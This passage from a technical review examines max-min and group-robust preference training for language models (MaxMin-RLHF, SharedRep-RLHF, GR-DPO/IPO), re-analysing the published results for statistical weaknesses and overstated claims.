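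The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and groups with more directly opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. In the first pair of groups, P1, group A wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In P2, A wanted concise answers and B wanted very informative ones. In P3, A wanted answers that sounded like a witty close friend, and B wanted unfriendly ones.

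Each group had 40 simulated annotators, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering step placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

To show the effect of pooling the groups' data, Chakraborty and colleagues also fitted single reward models to P1 data with different ratios of A to B. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which the model preferred the same answer as the group. The last column, calculated for this report, averages the groups' results, weighted by their share of the training data.

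| Ratio A:B | Majority (A) | Minority (B) | Equal average | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model ranks the minority's answers less accurately than chance. Both groups' accuracies are always multiples of 0.4 points, which is consistent with 250 test pairs per group and a standard error of about 3 points, far smaller than the minority's 28-point fall. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate total accuracy by weighting the two groups equally, and this average falls by 12 points. Weighted by population, accuracy is the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy on data from this population would miss the minority's fall.

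The groups are also less opposed than their instructions suggest. When two groups disagree about a pair, a single reward model can match only one of them, so its accuracies for the two groups can add up to more than 100% only if the groups agree on some pairs. At a 1:1 ratio they add up to 137%, so the groups must have agreed on at least 37% of the test pairs if both groups' pairs came from the same pool.

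### Who pays for the minority's gain

After policy training, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each model's answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts from the Koala evaluation set. The baselines used PPO with a single pooled reward model, trained at each ratio. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Training | P1: A | P1: B | P2: A | P2: B | P3: A | P3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
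| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

Group B does better under max-min training in all twelve comparisons. Group A does better in nine of them, and its largest loss is about one point. However, a max-min policy can't beat the best average-trained policy on the average objective if both use the same rewards and weights.

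Part of the explanation is that the published average, which covers only P3, weights the two groups equally. The table below shows max-min's lead over each baseline, in points, first with equal weights and then with the baseline's own population weights.

| Baseline | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 1.6 → 0.7 | 4.4 → 3.7 |
| 6:1 | 7.3 → 4.0 | 4.5 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 1.0 |
| 10:1 | 8.7 → 3.5 | 5.3 → 1.4 | 6.2 → 2.6 |

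The leads shrink, in several cases by more than half, but they remain positive. Reweighting alone therefore doesn't remove the apparent free gain.

Sampling error is large enough to produce the 2.6-point lead on P3. A win rate near 50% on 50 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}$, or about 7 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has one of about 10. When the results for two groups are averaged, the standard error of the lead is about 7 points with equal weights and about 9 with 10:1 weights. The lead on P3 is less than a third of the latter. Using the same prompts for every model reduces the error somewhat, because easy and hard prompts affect all models alike.

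The number of judgments also seems to have varied. Fifty judgments would give whole percentages, even with ties counted as half a win, but 57.78% matches 26 wins out of 45, and 51.97% requires more than 50 judgments. Judging the same prompts repeatedly would average out the judge's inconsistency, but not the luck of which prompts were in the set.

The win rates for group A, the majority, give an idea of how noisy the results are. A pooled model should serve the majority better as its share of the training data rises, but group A's win rate on P1 goes from 56.0 to 57.8, then 54.8, then 55.1, and its win rate on P2 is just as erratic.

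Averaged over the three pairs, group B (the minority) gains 11.8 points against the 10:1 baselines, about twice the standard error of 5.8 if the pairs are independent. Group A (the majority) gains 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +13. This is moderate evidence that the minority gained, but it doesn't rule out a majority loss of several points, which would be large enough to matter.

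Even the minority's gain may not come from the max-min objective. Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering 60 training annotators divided evenly between the groups, and their tables have a single max-min row for all ratios. The max-min policy therefore seems to have had far more minority data than the 10:1 baseline. Only the 1:1 baseline had a comparable mix, and the max-min policy beat it for group B by an average of 4.3 points, less than one standard error.

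The abstract of the original preprint claimed that win rates rose by more than 16% on average and by over 33% for minority groups, without any compromise for the majority. The conference abstract gives no percentages. The 33% is a relative gain and corresponds to group B on P1, where the win rate rises from 45.08 to 60.00, or 14.9 points, compared with the 10:1 baseline. The same comparison gives 22% on P2 and 23% on P3. The average gain at 10:1 exceeds 16% only on P1. Across the three pairs it is about 13%, or about 5% when the groups are weighted by population.

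### When the worst-off group is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested MaxMin-RLHF on unbalanced data, using the film reviews, again with a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The minority's score fell as its share of the data fell. The two groups' scores were nearly equal only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

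Their explanation is that each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. The error in its parameters shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error is about ten times as large as it would be with the full dataset. Max-min training is especially sensitive to these errors because it uses the estimates both to select the group to help and to determine what would help it.

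SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective but connects the reward models:

$$r_u(x,y)=\big\langle\phi(x,y),\,B\,w_u\big\rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features that a language model computes from the prompt and response. The matrix $B$ combines them into $K$ traits, such as brevity or correctness. The vector $w_u$ holds group $u$'s weights on those traits, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Everyone's comparisons are used to fit $B$, but only group $u$'s own are used to fit $w_u$. If both groups like correct answers, the model can learn to recognise them from the majority's data, and the minority's few comparisons are needed only to estimate how much weight that group puts on correctness.

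Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error for every group then shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This can't hold for their experiments, which had two groups and at least two traits, because sharing restricts the possible reward models only when there are fewer traits than groups. With two traits, one column of $B$ can be the majority's reward parameters and the other the minority's. The best joint fit is then identical to two separate fits, and the small group's estimate is no more accurate than it would be without sharing. The proof in the extended version, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), wrongly applies one group's error vector to everyone's data. Any benefit in these experiments must come from how training proceeds, for example because the majority's data has already shaped the shared layer when training stops.

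Their bound on the amount of data needed has a similar problem. It relies on a lemma stating that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy is most spread out over responses. The earlier example of a majority with rewards of 5 and 5 and a minority with rewards of 1 and 0 contradicts this. With a uniform reference model, the majority's best policy is more spread out, but the minority is worse off. The support for SharedRep-RLHF therefore comes from its experiments.

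### Results for shared reward models

Mukherjee and colleagues tested three tasks, each with majority and minority preferences built from automatic scores.

- In the film-review task, with GPT-2, the majority wanted brevity alone. The minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity.
- The arithmetic task used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to Socratic explanation, which proceeds by guiding questions.
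- In the dialogue task, with TinyLlama-1.1B, the minority cared only about helpfulness. The majority weighted harmlessness at 70% and helpfulness at 30%.

The baseline was MaxMin-RLHF with separate reward models. A second comparison policy, the skyline, was trained with max-min on the true scores to show what perfect reward models would achieve. Win rate in these experiments is the share of test prompts on which a policy outscores the skyline. No baseline used a pooled reward model, so the experiments compare ways of estimating rewards for max-min training and can't show whether max-min training beats average training.

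For film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's mean score at every share tested, from 0.590 to 0.687 when the minority was 1% of the data and from 0.673 to 0.725 when it was 20%. The skyline reached 0.808. The minority's win rate rose by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

The extended version also reports the majority's scores. Under MaxMin-RLHF the majority scored lower than the minority at every minority share, so by the true scores the majority was the worst-off group. At a 1% minority share, the majority's mean score was 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF. Max-min training is supposed to raise the lowest group score, and by that measure the improvement is much larger than the minority's scores suggest. But a shortage of minority data doesn't directly explain why a group with 99% of the comparisons scored so low. Errors in the minority's reward model may have made the minority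 look worse off than it was, so training kept favouring it.

In the same setting, the majority's win rate fell from 26.7% to 21.3%, although its mean score rose. MaxMin-RLHF therefore beat the skyline more often but had a much lower average, so its failures were worse. Neither paper reports the lower tail of the scores, which would show this difference directly.

The arithmetic results are more mixed. The table shows win rates against the skyline, in per cent.

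| Minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9 | 29.7 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 25.3 | 30.4 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 28.9 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 15% | 30.5 | 24.9 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 31.7 | 22.8 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

The abstract's "gain of up to 20% in win rate" comes from the row with a 5% minority, where the minority's win rate rises by 20.4 percentage points and the majority's falls by 20.9. Weighted by population, the overall win rate drops from about 29% to 10%. At minority shares of 1% and 10%, both groups do better with shared reward models.

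The minority did better under MaxMin-RLHF by 5.6 points at 15% and by 8.9 points at 20%. These results fit the idea that separate reward models work once a group has enough data, but they conflict with the claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that their method consistently outperforms MaxMin-RLHF.

Under this explanation, more minority data should also help the minority, but the arithmetic results don't follow that pattern. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority falls from 19.9% to 4.9% when the minority's share rises from 1% to 5%. SharedRep-RLHF's falls from 29.7% to 22.8% between 1% and 20%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a win rate is about 1 point. The choice of test problems therefore can't explain these drops, but differences between training runs might. The published error margins on the mean scores, 0.002 to 0.004, are too narrow to include much variation between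 runs. Several runs with different random seeds at each share would show whether the 5% result is typical.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the dialogue results as preliminary. The larger group was again worse off, with mean scores below zero. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's mean from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, so by the max-min criterion it did worse than the method it was meant to improve. At 10%, the majority's scores under the two methods were −0.221 and −0.244, a difference within the error margins. The skyline gave the majority 0.442, so neither method learned reward models good enough to come near what max-min training could achieve on this task.

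The choice of $K$ may also favour SharedRep-RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues compared scores and win rates for several values of $K$, and used two traits for the film reviews and dialogue and sixteen for arithmetic. They don't describe a comparable search for MaxMin-RLHF, which has no such setting.

### Limits of simulated annotators and model judges

Members of a simulated group are unusually alike. All 40 members of a GPT-4 group follow the same one-sentence instruction, so they differ only through randomness in GPT-4's answers and the pairs they happen to judge. The clustering step had to find two sharply defined groups and was given the number of groups. Its perfect result is weak evidence of how it would perform in a population where members of one group disagree and some people fall between groups. Because members of a simulated group share the same preferences, the group's average also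 describes each individual, so these experiments can't detect a badly served person inside a well-served group.

When GPT-4 is both annotator and judge, the policy learns from GPT-4's labels of which answers are unfriendly, and GPT-4 then judges whether the policy's answers are unfriendly. A high win rate therefore shows that the training signal reached the policy, but not that people who want blunt answers would agree with GPT-4's judgments.

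A preference that GPT-4 applies whichever group it simulates can also look like a gain for both groups. P3 is the clearest case. If the judge considered only tone, a friendlier policy would win more often for A and less often for B, and the two win rates would add up to about 100%. For max-min they add up to 113%. The policy may have improved in a way GPT-4 favors under either instruction, such as fluency or length. Or the tested model may have received the group's instruction too, since the prompts are worded "Generate/Choose a response". In that case a single model could be friendly to one group and unfriendly to the other, and the conflict would largely disappear. Chakraborty and colleagues don't state whether the tested model received the instruction. A judge with no group instruction would help separate general quality from group preference, and a human judge would also test how accurately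 GPT-4 represents the groups' preferences.

Rule-based annotators avoid the shared-taste problem but don't record how strong each preference is. In the film-review and arithmetic tests, the response with the higher score always wins the comparison, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.5. If a reward model can reproduce all these choices, widening every reward gap always improves the Bradley-Terry fit. The size of the fitted rewards then depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalizes large parameters. Max-min training compares those sizes across groups to decide which group is worst off, although the choices contain no information about how large each group's rewards should be.

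The linear reward formula used by Mukherjee and colleagues fixes an arbitrary zero point, which undermines their argument that it makes the comparison of rewards between groups well defined. Adding the same vector to the features of every response leaves all predicted choices unchanged, but it can raise one group's rewards relative to another's and so change which group the algorithm helps.

A group's score may also be a poor measure of helpfulness. In the arithmetic task, a wrong answer with a brevity score of 0.9 gets 0.72 from the majority group, while a correct answer with a brevity score of 0.6 gets 0.68. The published results combine correctness and style in one score per group, so a policy could score higher while solving fewer problems.

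## Experiments on opinions and ratings collected from people

Opinion surveys provide real groups and preferences for experiments. After testing group-robust DPO on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues tested it on survey answers from five countries. They scored the trained model on how well it picked out each country's most common answer, without having people rate its output.

### How group-robust DPO sets its weights

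The method minimises the largest of the groups' DPO losses. Write $\mathcal{D}_g$ for group $g$'s preference pairs and $\alpha_g$ for a set of group weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The objective is then

$$\min_\pi\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)=\min_\pi\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

As in the dual of the max-min problem, a worst case over groups becomes a worst case over weights. MaxMin-RLHF switches its whole attention to the worst-off group in each round, whereas group-robust DPO moves the weights gradually. With $N$ pairs in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, each step goes as follows:

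1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, then one of its preference pairs.
2. Compute the policy's DPO loss $\ell$ on that pair.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the policy to reduce $\ell$, with the size of the update multiplied by $\alpha_gN/N_g$.

(The paper prints the loss without its minus sign, which would reverse both updates. The text around the algorithm makes the intended direction clear.)

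The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size, so that a group doesn't gain weight just because its pairs are drawn more often. Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the pairs with an average loss of 0.5, and a minority supplies 20% with an average loss of 0.9. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta=0.1$. Five draws contain, on average, four majority pairs and one minority pair. With the correction, the exponents add up to 0.25 for the majority and 0.45 for the minority, so the minority's weight rises to 0.55. Without it, they would add up to 0.20 and 0.09, and the minority's weight would fall to 0.47 despite its higher loss.

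Ordinary DPO already gives more weight to pairs that the policy misranks. Its gradient for a pair contains the factor $\sigma(r(y_l)-r(y_w))$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the policy, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The factor is 0.88 if the policy scores the rejected response two points above the chosen one, and 0.12 if it scores the chosen response two points higher. Group-robust DPO multiplies this factor by the group's weight, so a pair counts most when the policy misranks it and has also done poorly on the rest of the pair's group.

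The weights depend on accumulated loss, so a group that had high losses early in training keeps its extra weight after it has caught up. The extra weight disappears only after other groups have had higher losses for a while.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that carefully weighted versions of existing losses are enough. This fits the mathematics of the max-min objective, whose solution is also the solution to ordinary training under one particular set of weights. A plain DPO run with fixed group weights chosen on validation data would therefore be a useful control, since it would show whether the adaptive updates add anything beyond a good choice of weights.

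### A squared loss with a finite target

Ramesh and colleagues used a different loss for the survey test. Preference datasets often hold only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the chosen response appears to win every time. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses, so training can drive the rejected response's probability towards zero, however strong the KL penalty is set to be.

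Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method by Azar and colleagues, sets a finite target for the gap. Write

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

for how much more the policy has raised the chosen response than the rejected one. The IPO loss is the average of

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

so it penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. The group-robust version, GR-IPO, minimises the largest of the groups' IPO losses.

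For log-linear policies with a uniform reference model, each policy update in GR-IPO has an exact solution. The loss is then a least-squares problem, and for fixed group weights the best parameters are

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}(S^\top WS)^{-1}S^\top W\mathbf{1}$$

Each row of $S$ is the difference between the features of a chosen response and those of the rejected one. The diagonal matrix $W$ gives each pair from group $g$ a weight of $\alpha_g/N_g$, so the group's total weight is $\alpha_g$ however many pairs it has. The algorithm computes each group's loss on all of that group's data, updates the weights and solves the regression again. Ramesh and colleagues could do this in their simulations but had to use gradient steps for the language model.

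### Limiting how much the worst group counts

The compromise that Ramesh and colleagues propose between the average and the worst case gives each group a fixed weight $\mu_g$:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Setting $\chi=0$ gives ordinary weighted DPO, and $\chi=1$ gives group-robust DPO. In between, the effective weight of a group is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g$, which is always at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi=0.5$, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight.

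The minimum weight matters most for groups that are already well served, which get no weight under the pure worst-case objective. With any $\chi$ below 1 and positive $\mu_g$, reducing any group's loss improves the objective. A developer worried about harming other groups could therefore start with the minimum-weight version, but the main experiments use the full worst case.

### Artificial groups with the same preferences

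In their first check, Ramesh and colleagues compared the group-robust methods with plain DPO and IPO, and with importance-sampling versions, which weight each pair inversely to its group's size. They used two groups, 300 preference pairs per dataset and 20 random seeds. Each prompt was a point $(x_0,x_1)$ in a unit square, and each response was one of eight numbered actions.

They tried three ways of making the groups unequal.

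- In the first, the groups differed only in size, at a ratio of 20 to 80. The group-robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than the baselines, but importance sampling came close, since it corrects for size too.
- In the second, the groups were equally large but had different distributions of responses, which made one group's preferences harder to learn. Pairs with widely separated rewards are easier to tell apart than pairs with similar rewards. Importance sampling has no effect when group sizes are equal, and the group-robust methods did better than both baselines.
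- In the third, the groups differed in both respects. Here the group-robust methods had their clearest lead, both in worst-group loss and in worst-group reward error, the amount of true reward a group loses because the policy picks the wrong action.

These results support the claim that adaptive weights help when one group is harder to learn. They say little about conflicting values, because the two groups want exactly the same things. With the published features and parameters, the reward of action $y$ works out as

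$$r(x,y)=m\,(\cos\pi x_0+\cos\pi x_1)+\frac{3}{m}\,(\sin\pi x_0+\sin\pi x_1),\qquad m=1+\frac{y}{8}$$

for both groups. Ramesh and colleagues swapped neighbouring features between the groups and swapped the reward parameters as well, and the two swaps cancel out.

The difficulty arises because the policy uses one set of four parameters for both groups. Parameters that are right for the first group are applied to the second group's features in the wrong order, so the policy chooses the wrong action for the second group in about a third of the square. The policy has to compromise between two encodings of the same preferences. Something similar may happen in a language model if learning about one group interferes with what it has learned about another, but a better representation would remove this conflict without harming either group.

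The preprint version includes a variation in which the groups really disagree. Both groups have the same features there, and only the reward parameters are swapped. The groups then prefer different actions in about a third of the square, and the policy can't tell which group it is serving. The results were more mixed:

- When the groups differed only in size, group-robust DPO was slightly better than importance sampling, while GR-IPO merely matched it.
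- When one group was harder to learn, group-robust DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error of all the methods. GR-IPO improved the worst-group loss but had a higher worst-group reward error than plain IPO, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

GR-IPO's failure shows that the worst group's loss can fall while the policy makes worse choices for the worst-off group. The squared loss measures how close each gap is to its target, and a policy can come closer on average and still rank the wrong action first. Ramesh and colleagues report in the main text that the robust methods consistently outperform the alternatives, but GR-IPO does not in this variation. GR-IPO is the method they then used on the survey data.

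### Survey answers from five countries

GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset by Durmus and colleagues, contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion, technology and the media. For each question, it gives the share of people in a country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues used the answers from Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712).

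Each prompt read "Opinion of people in (country-name) on: (question)", followed by the options, and the response was a single letter. Ramesh and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, to give each country's most common answer. For preference training, they used that answer as the chosen response and a random other option as the rejected one. They then compared IPO with GR-IPO over five random seeds, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, on all layers.

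GR-IPO had a lower loss for the worst-off country and a higher accuracy for the country with the lowest accuracy. It also reduced the difference in loss between the best-served and worst-served countries. Ramesh and colleagues show these results in charts without stating the values in the text, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

The experiments used two measures of accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which training raised the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. Log-probability accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of a wrong one from 0.9 to 0.7, the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy, but the model would still usually give the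 wrong answer. Log-probability accuracy is therefore closer to what a user would see. Log-probability accuracy rose under both methods, and the worst-off country did better under GR-IPO.

Neither measure requires the model to rank the most common answer above all the others. Each pair compares that answer with only one alternative, so a model that guesses would get half the pairs right even on a question with five options.

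Two countries, numbered 2 and 5 in the charts, had the lowest accuracy before preference training and remained the worst off. GR-IPO raised the weights of these two and lowered those of the other three. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these two are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 items. Japan has the most data of the five, so a shortage of data couldn't explain its low accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model, which they say "inherently struggles" with these two groups.

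### How firm the survey result is

Ramesh and colleagues kept only 10% of the data for testing, which leaves about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. With so few questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 8 points for China and 5 for Japan. Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of this error. Using more random seeds averages out differences between training runs, but it doesn't reduce the error from having few questions.

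Taking the minimum over countries makes the problem worse. If a model had a true accuracy of 75% for all five countries, the lowest of the five measured accuracies would still be about 7 points below that on average, by chance alone. Part of any observed gap between the best-served and worst-served countries is therefore noise, and the country with the lowest measured accuracy in a small test set may not be the one the model serves worst.

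The two methods also differed in learning rate and schedule. Ramesh and colleagues used the learning rate they found best for each method, which was $6\times10^{-5}$ for GR-IPO and $3\times10^{-5}$ for IPO. Both runs cut the learning rate by a factor of ten when the validation loss stopped improving, but IPO used the average loss over groups and GR-IPO used the worst group's loss. GR-IPO's schedule was thus tuned to one of the measures on which they then compared the methods. An IPO run with the same schedule would show how much the schedule contributed to the difference in results.

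The survey test also lacks a comparison with importance sampling, although the simulations include one. Importance sampling would give each country equal total weight, so the comparison would separate the effect of unequal amounts of data from that of unequal difficulty. The country with the most data has 2.3 times as much as the country with the least, so correcting for this imbalance alone could matter.

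The loss values are hard to interpret because they depend on $\beta$. At the $\beta=0.01$ used here, the target for $h$ is 50. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so $h=0$ and the loss for every country starts at $50^2=2500$, regardless of the model's accuracy there. To reach the target, training would have to raise the odds of the right letter over the wrong one by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. A lower loss may therefore mean that the model has become more certain of answers it already had right, so accuracy is the better measure.

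Large losses also explain why the step size for the group weights is so small, $5\times10^{-7}$. If two countries start with equal weights and one country's loss stays 200 above the other's for 10,000 steps, its weight grows to 2.7 times the other's. With the DPO loss, which is usually below 1, the same step size would leave the weights almost unchanged. Anyone who changes $\beta$ in GR-IPO would also have to retune the step size.

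The main open question about the method's downsides is how it affects the best-served countries. The gap between countries can narrow because the worst-served gain, the best-served lose, or both. The worst group's loss fell, so at least some of the change was a gain, but Ramesh and colleagues don't say in the text whether any country ended up worse off than under IPO. They warn in both versions of the paper that the worst-case objective can lower average performance, and add in the conference version that the best-served group may also lose. They also say that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced in size and similarly difficult. A developer can check both conditions before training by counting the pairs in each group and measuring the reference model's accuracy on each group.

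### Naming the country removes most of the conflict

Each prompt names the country, so a model can correctly answer A for Egypt and B for Japan, and the ordinary optimum is also a max-min optimum. Ramesh and colleagues therefore minimize the worst group's loss in fitting preferences, since limited data and shared parameters can make a model fit one group worse than the others. The survey test measures how well the group weights correct this.

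The task is also more a test of knowledge than of values. The model has to predict what people in a named country told a survey, and a historian who shares none of their opinions could do this well. The worst-off groups here are those whose answers Gemma-2B predicts least accurately, whereas the groups in the GPT-4 experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues wanted different kinds of answers to the same request.

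Without the country's name, the model would have to choose one answer to each question for all five countries. Wherever their most common answers differ, the model's answer would fail to match at least one of them. A max-min policy would have to spread these mismatches across countries, and its average accuracy would probably fall below that of a policy trained on the average. Running the same questions with and without the country's name would show how much of the gain remains when the groups have to share an answer.

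The named version also requires the system to know which group a person belongs to. Users rarely state their nationality, and a system that guesses may apply the wrong group's preferences. The method needs group labels during training as well. Ramesh and colleagues suggest clustering or expert advice where labels are missing, but they test only known groups.

### The most common answer is not a judgement of quality

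Ramesh and colleagues describe the goal as matching the distribution of opinion in each country, but their training pairs record only each country's most common answer. A question on which a country splits 51 to 49 produces the same chosen response as one on which it splits 95 to 5, so the trained model will probably give the majority's answer with near certainty in both cases.

The IPO loss could have preserved more of this information. If one of two answers wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, the loss is lowest at

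$$h=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.01$, sampling the chosen answer from the survey shares would have produced targets of around 1 for a 51:49 split and 45 for a 95:5 split. Always choosing the winner sets both targets to 50.

The max-min rule therefore applies between countries, while simple majority rule applies within them. The 49% who disagree with the majority in their country are absent from the training data, so even a model with perfect accuracy for every country would not reflect their views. When the groups are this large, a method meant to protect minorities can still leave out the minorities within each group.

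Reducing each country to one answer also makes the method's task easier, because it hides disagreement within the country. With one judgement per person, the algorithm would again risk giving a group more weight because of a loss that training can't remove.

Survey answers record people's views on issues, not their opinions of a chatbot's responses. Someone who supports a policy may still want an assistant to explain both sides of it, and someone who opposes it may find a well-argued defence helpful. Because the test has no open-ended responses to rate as helpful, biased or harmful, it can't measure how much group-robust training reduces average helpfulness or how it affects rare harmful outputs. Measuring those effects would require members of each group to compare answers from the group-robust model and the baseline without knowing which is which.

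### Later comparisons with group-robust DPO

Two papers from 2026 include group-robust training among their baselines. Neither uses groups of people, but both report their results as numbers, whereas the survey test gives only charts.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three kinds of protection against differences between training and test data. One of them reweights groups, limiting how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. Jian and Yang report results for this one alone under the name TPO (Group). The method of Ramesh and colleagues is a special case of TPO (Group).

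The groups are six clusters that an algorithm found in a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. The experiments trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and measured the share of preference pairs that each ranked correctly. The table shows the difference in accuracy between TPO (Group) and plain DPO, in percentage points, calculated from the published figures.

| Test data | Qwen: worst group | Qwen: average | LLaMA: worst group | LLaMA: average |
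|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | −0.51 | −1.97 | +0.83 | +0.28 |
| Different group shares | +0.61 | +1.16 | −0.05 | +0.38 |
| Reworded prompts | +1.30 | +0.29 | +0.43 | +0.51 |
| Different preferences | +1.08 | −0.62 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| All three changes | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.29 | +0.10 |

Accuracy for the worst group rises in six of the ten comparisons, and the mean change over all ten is a gain of 0.35 points. Average accuracy is almost unchanged, with a mean difference of −0.04 points. The largest drop in average accuracy, almost 2 points, occurs for Qwen on data like those used in training, where the worst group also loses accuracy. If the limit on the weights was tight, unrestricted group-robust DPO might produce larger gains or losses than these.

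Other kinds of protection helped the worst group more in the Qwen experiments. A version of TPO that trains against small changes to the prompt's internal representation, without reweighting the groups, raised worst-group accuracy by 3.3 to 6.0 points over DPO. Worst-group accuracy in these data may therefore have been low because the model generalised poorly to new prompts, which extra weight on the same examples does little to fix. But such gains do not always carry over to another model. WDPO, which guards against shifts in the preference data as a whole, raised Qwen's worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points on data like the training set but lowered LLaMA's by 2.0.

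In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested group-robust DPO on questions about European financial regulation. They trained Llama 3.2-3B on 359 preference pairs and had three language models score its answers to 100 new questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The results are averages over all questions, so they measure any loss of overall quality but not the benefit to any group.

| Model | Judges' score | Share of questions won against the untrained model | Citation F1 | Words per answer |
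|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.085 | 49% | 0.229 | 237 |
| Group-robust DPO | 2.056 | 49% | 0.229 | 200 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.281 | 68% | 0.181 | 300 |

Citation F1 measures how well the legal references in an answer match those in the regulator's official answer. Group-robust DPO matches plain DPO on this measure and trails it by 0.03 points on the judges' score, possibly because its answers are shorter. The judges gave their highest scores to the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which wrote the longest answers and cited about three times as many sources as the others, many of them wrongly. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges mistook a dense list of references for good evidence.

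Both preference-trained models had a lower citation F1 than the untrained model (0.229 against 0.245), so neither method improved the only measure that didn't use a language model as the judge. With 100 questions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of 5 points, so a drop of several points in average helpfulness could easily go undetected.

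## Experiments with separate reward models for separate goals

A person can want the same answer to be, for example, useful, safe and funny. Developers can give each goal its own reward model and train the language model to raise whichever score is lowest. This is the max-min objective with goals in place of annotator groups.

Keeping the reward models separate can make them perform better. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both at once. The combined models often did worse than the single-goal ones, and neurons that promoted one goal often suppressed the other.

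### How scaling decides which goal is worst

Scores from different reward models have no common unit. One model may output a probability, and another may output any real number. Suppose a helpfulness model gives two answers scores of 1 and 0, while a harmlessness model gives them 0 and 1. A policy that writes the first answer 60% of the time averages 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, so harmlessness is the lowest-scoring goal. If a developer doubles all the harmlessness scores, their average becomes 0.8 and helpfulness becomes the lowest-scoring goal, although both models still rank the answers as before.

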